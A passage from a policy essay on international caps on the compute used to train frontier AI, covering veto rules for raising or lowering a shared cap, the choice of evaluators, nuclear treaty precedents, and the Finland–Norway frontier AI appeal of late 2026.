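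The draft's text supports the critics. It gives the technical body and the council the power to change the limits, and the results of tests on smaller models are supposed to inform their decisions. But the conditions for ending the halt appear only as suggestions in the accompanying discussion, and no article requires the council to apply them. The council could keep the limit despite excellent evidence, or raise it as part of a trade deal, without breaking any rule. By the test used earlier for borderline proposals, this is a discretionary cap. Moving the conditions into the agreement itself would bring it much closer to a soft cap, although a required consensus about superintelligence might take so long to reach that the limit would never rise.

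### Raising a cap together

Raising a shared cap is harder than raising a national one, because governments with opposed interests have to judge the same evidence. For example, if the United States and China shared a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and an American developer submitted a safety case for going to 3 × 10²⁶, both governments would have to judge that case.

Countries would first need to settle who votes on raising the cap. Under MIRI's draft, only the two countries on the council vote, though they can invite others to the debate and may later admit new members. This keeps decisions quick, but every other country would bear the risk of a mistake without a vote. Adding voters makes it much harder to raise the cap if each has a veto. If each country has a 90 percent chance of approving a safe increase, and they decide independently, the increase passes 81 percent of the time with two countries,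 59 percent with five and 12 percent with twenty.

Requiring more than one state to approve an increase in the size cap makes mistakes less likely. If each state has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe increase, and their errors are independent, requiring two approvals instead of one reduces the chance that it passes from 20 to 4 percent. The real reduction would be smaller, because states that rely on the same test results will tend to make the same errors.

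A veto over increases suits a soft cap because the limit stays in place when states disagree. But a country that is behind could use its veto to hold the leader back while it catches up, and nobody could prove that its stated doubts about safety were insincere. The leader would be tempted to declare the evidence sufficient while it is still ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement gives up America's technological lead, so American negotiators would probably push to raise the cap early.

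A veto over reductions is more dangerous than a veto over increases. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the research ban, then after three years a cap still set at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either of the council's two members can refuse. It would be safer to let either member lower the cap alone and require both to agree to raise it, although a member could then lower it just to hurt the other's industry.

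The United States and China would also have to agree on whose evaluators to trust. The AI Futures Project expects this to be harder than it would be for the American government to choose auditors alone. China would be unlikely to approve a larger American model just because an American institute had called it safe. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's own staff would test models, and other governments might receive only a summary of the results. This would protect the developer's secrets but give those governments little evidence for such an important decision.

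Deeper access creates a different problem because a rival's evaluators would need to read training data and records that are among a company's most valuable secrets. Plan A avoids this by making all AI research public. The AI Futures Project thinks publication makes more sense under an international deal than for the United States alone, though the difference matters less if China would steal the research anyway.

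Finally, raising the limit for everyone would benefit some countries more than others. A country with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 87 days, while a country with 1,000 would need almost 24 years. Governments with few chips would get little from a higher limit except the risk, so they would have reason to oppose it unless they received a share of the benefits. The draft offers members security and supervised access to AI, and its outline of stages includes pooled resources for countries without their own programmes. A single monitored project would make sharing easier, but its members would still have to agree on who controlled it.

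### What nuclear treaties show

Scher and colleagues compare nearly every article of their draft agreement with earlier arms control, most often with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty offers countries peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The draft offers a similar bargain, in which the benefit is supervised use of AI chips.

Nuclear inspections show how much monitoring governments will accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Its work also offers a precedent for including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits the agency's inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

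The nuclear treaty's overall record is good, but perhaps not good enough for AI. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. Although the world has survived these failures, Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one country building superintelligence, so they propose enforcement powers that go far beyond the treaty's.

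Limits on AI are also harder to maintain than limits on nuclear material, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third every year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way, so a limit that worked in 1970 still works now.

Treaties without an end date can still end. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying Russia had cheated, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either.

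None of these agreements is a model for raising a soft cap. Nuclear limits either stay fixed or come down, and no treaty lets a state build more warheads once it has shown that they are safe. The closest comparison is the 2015 deal with Iran, in which the UN lifted most of its sanctions after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. That deal eased restrictions in return for a country's conduct, but it did not require anyone to judge whether a new technology was safe. Ten years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The nuclear record therefore supports the claim that rivals can inspect each other, but provides very little evidence on whether they could agree to raise a cap.

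### Diplomacy in late 2026

In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an international appeal about the most powerful AI models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

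Such an institution could verify safety under an international soft cap, and its thresholds could become a default limit. But the appeal does not propose any limit on training. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting of governments, and the developer could continue training during the talks.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the appeal when it launched on 21 September, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The president of the European Commission also signed. A day later, the number of countries had reached 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The appeal remains open to others.

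Without the United States and China, the signatories could not cap frontier models, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. The signatories do have some influence over hardware, because they include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. A coalition that controlled ASML's chip-making machines could slow the growth of computing power everywhere, but using them to pressure both the United States and China would take far more resolve than signing a statement.

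On 9 November, governments, researchers and several leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

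These steps resemble the early part of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, in which governments share information and build a coalition before anyone accepts a limit. But their path begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. The two countries would then warn each other before major training runs, and negotiate a cap only after that. Scher and colleagues also recommend AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials, which governments could set up immediately. A hotline would help each side tell an accident from an attack without requiring either to limit its own training.
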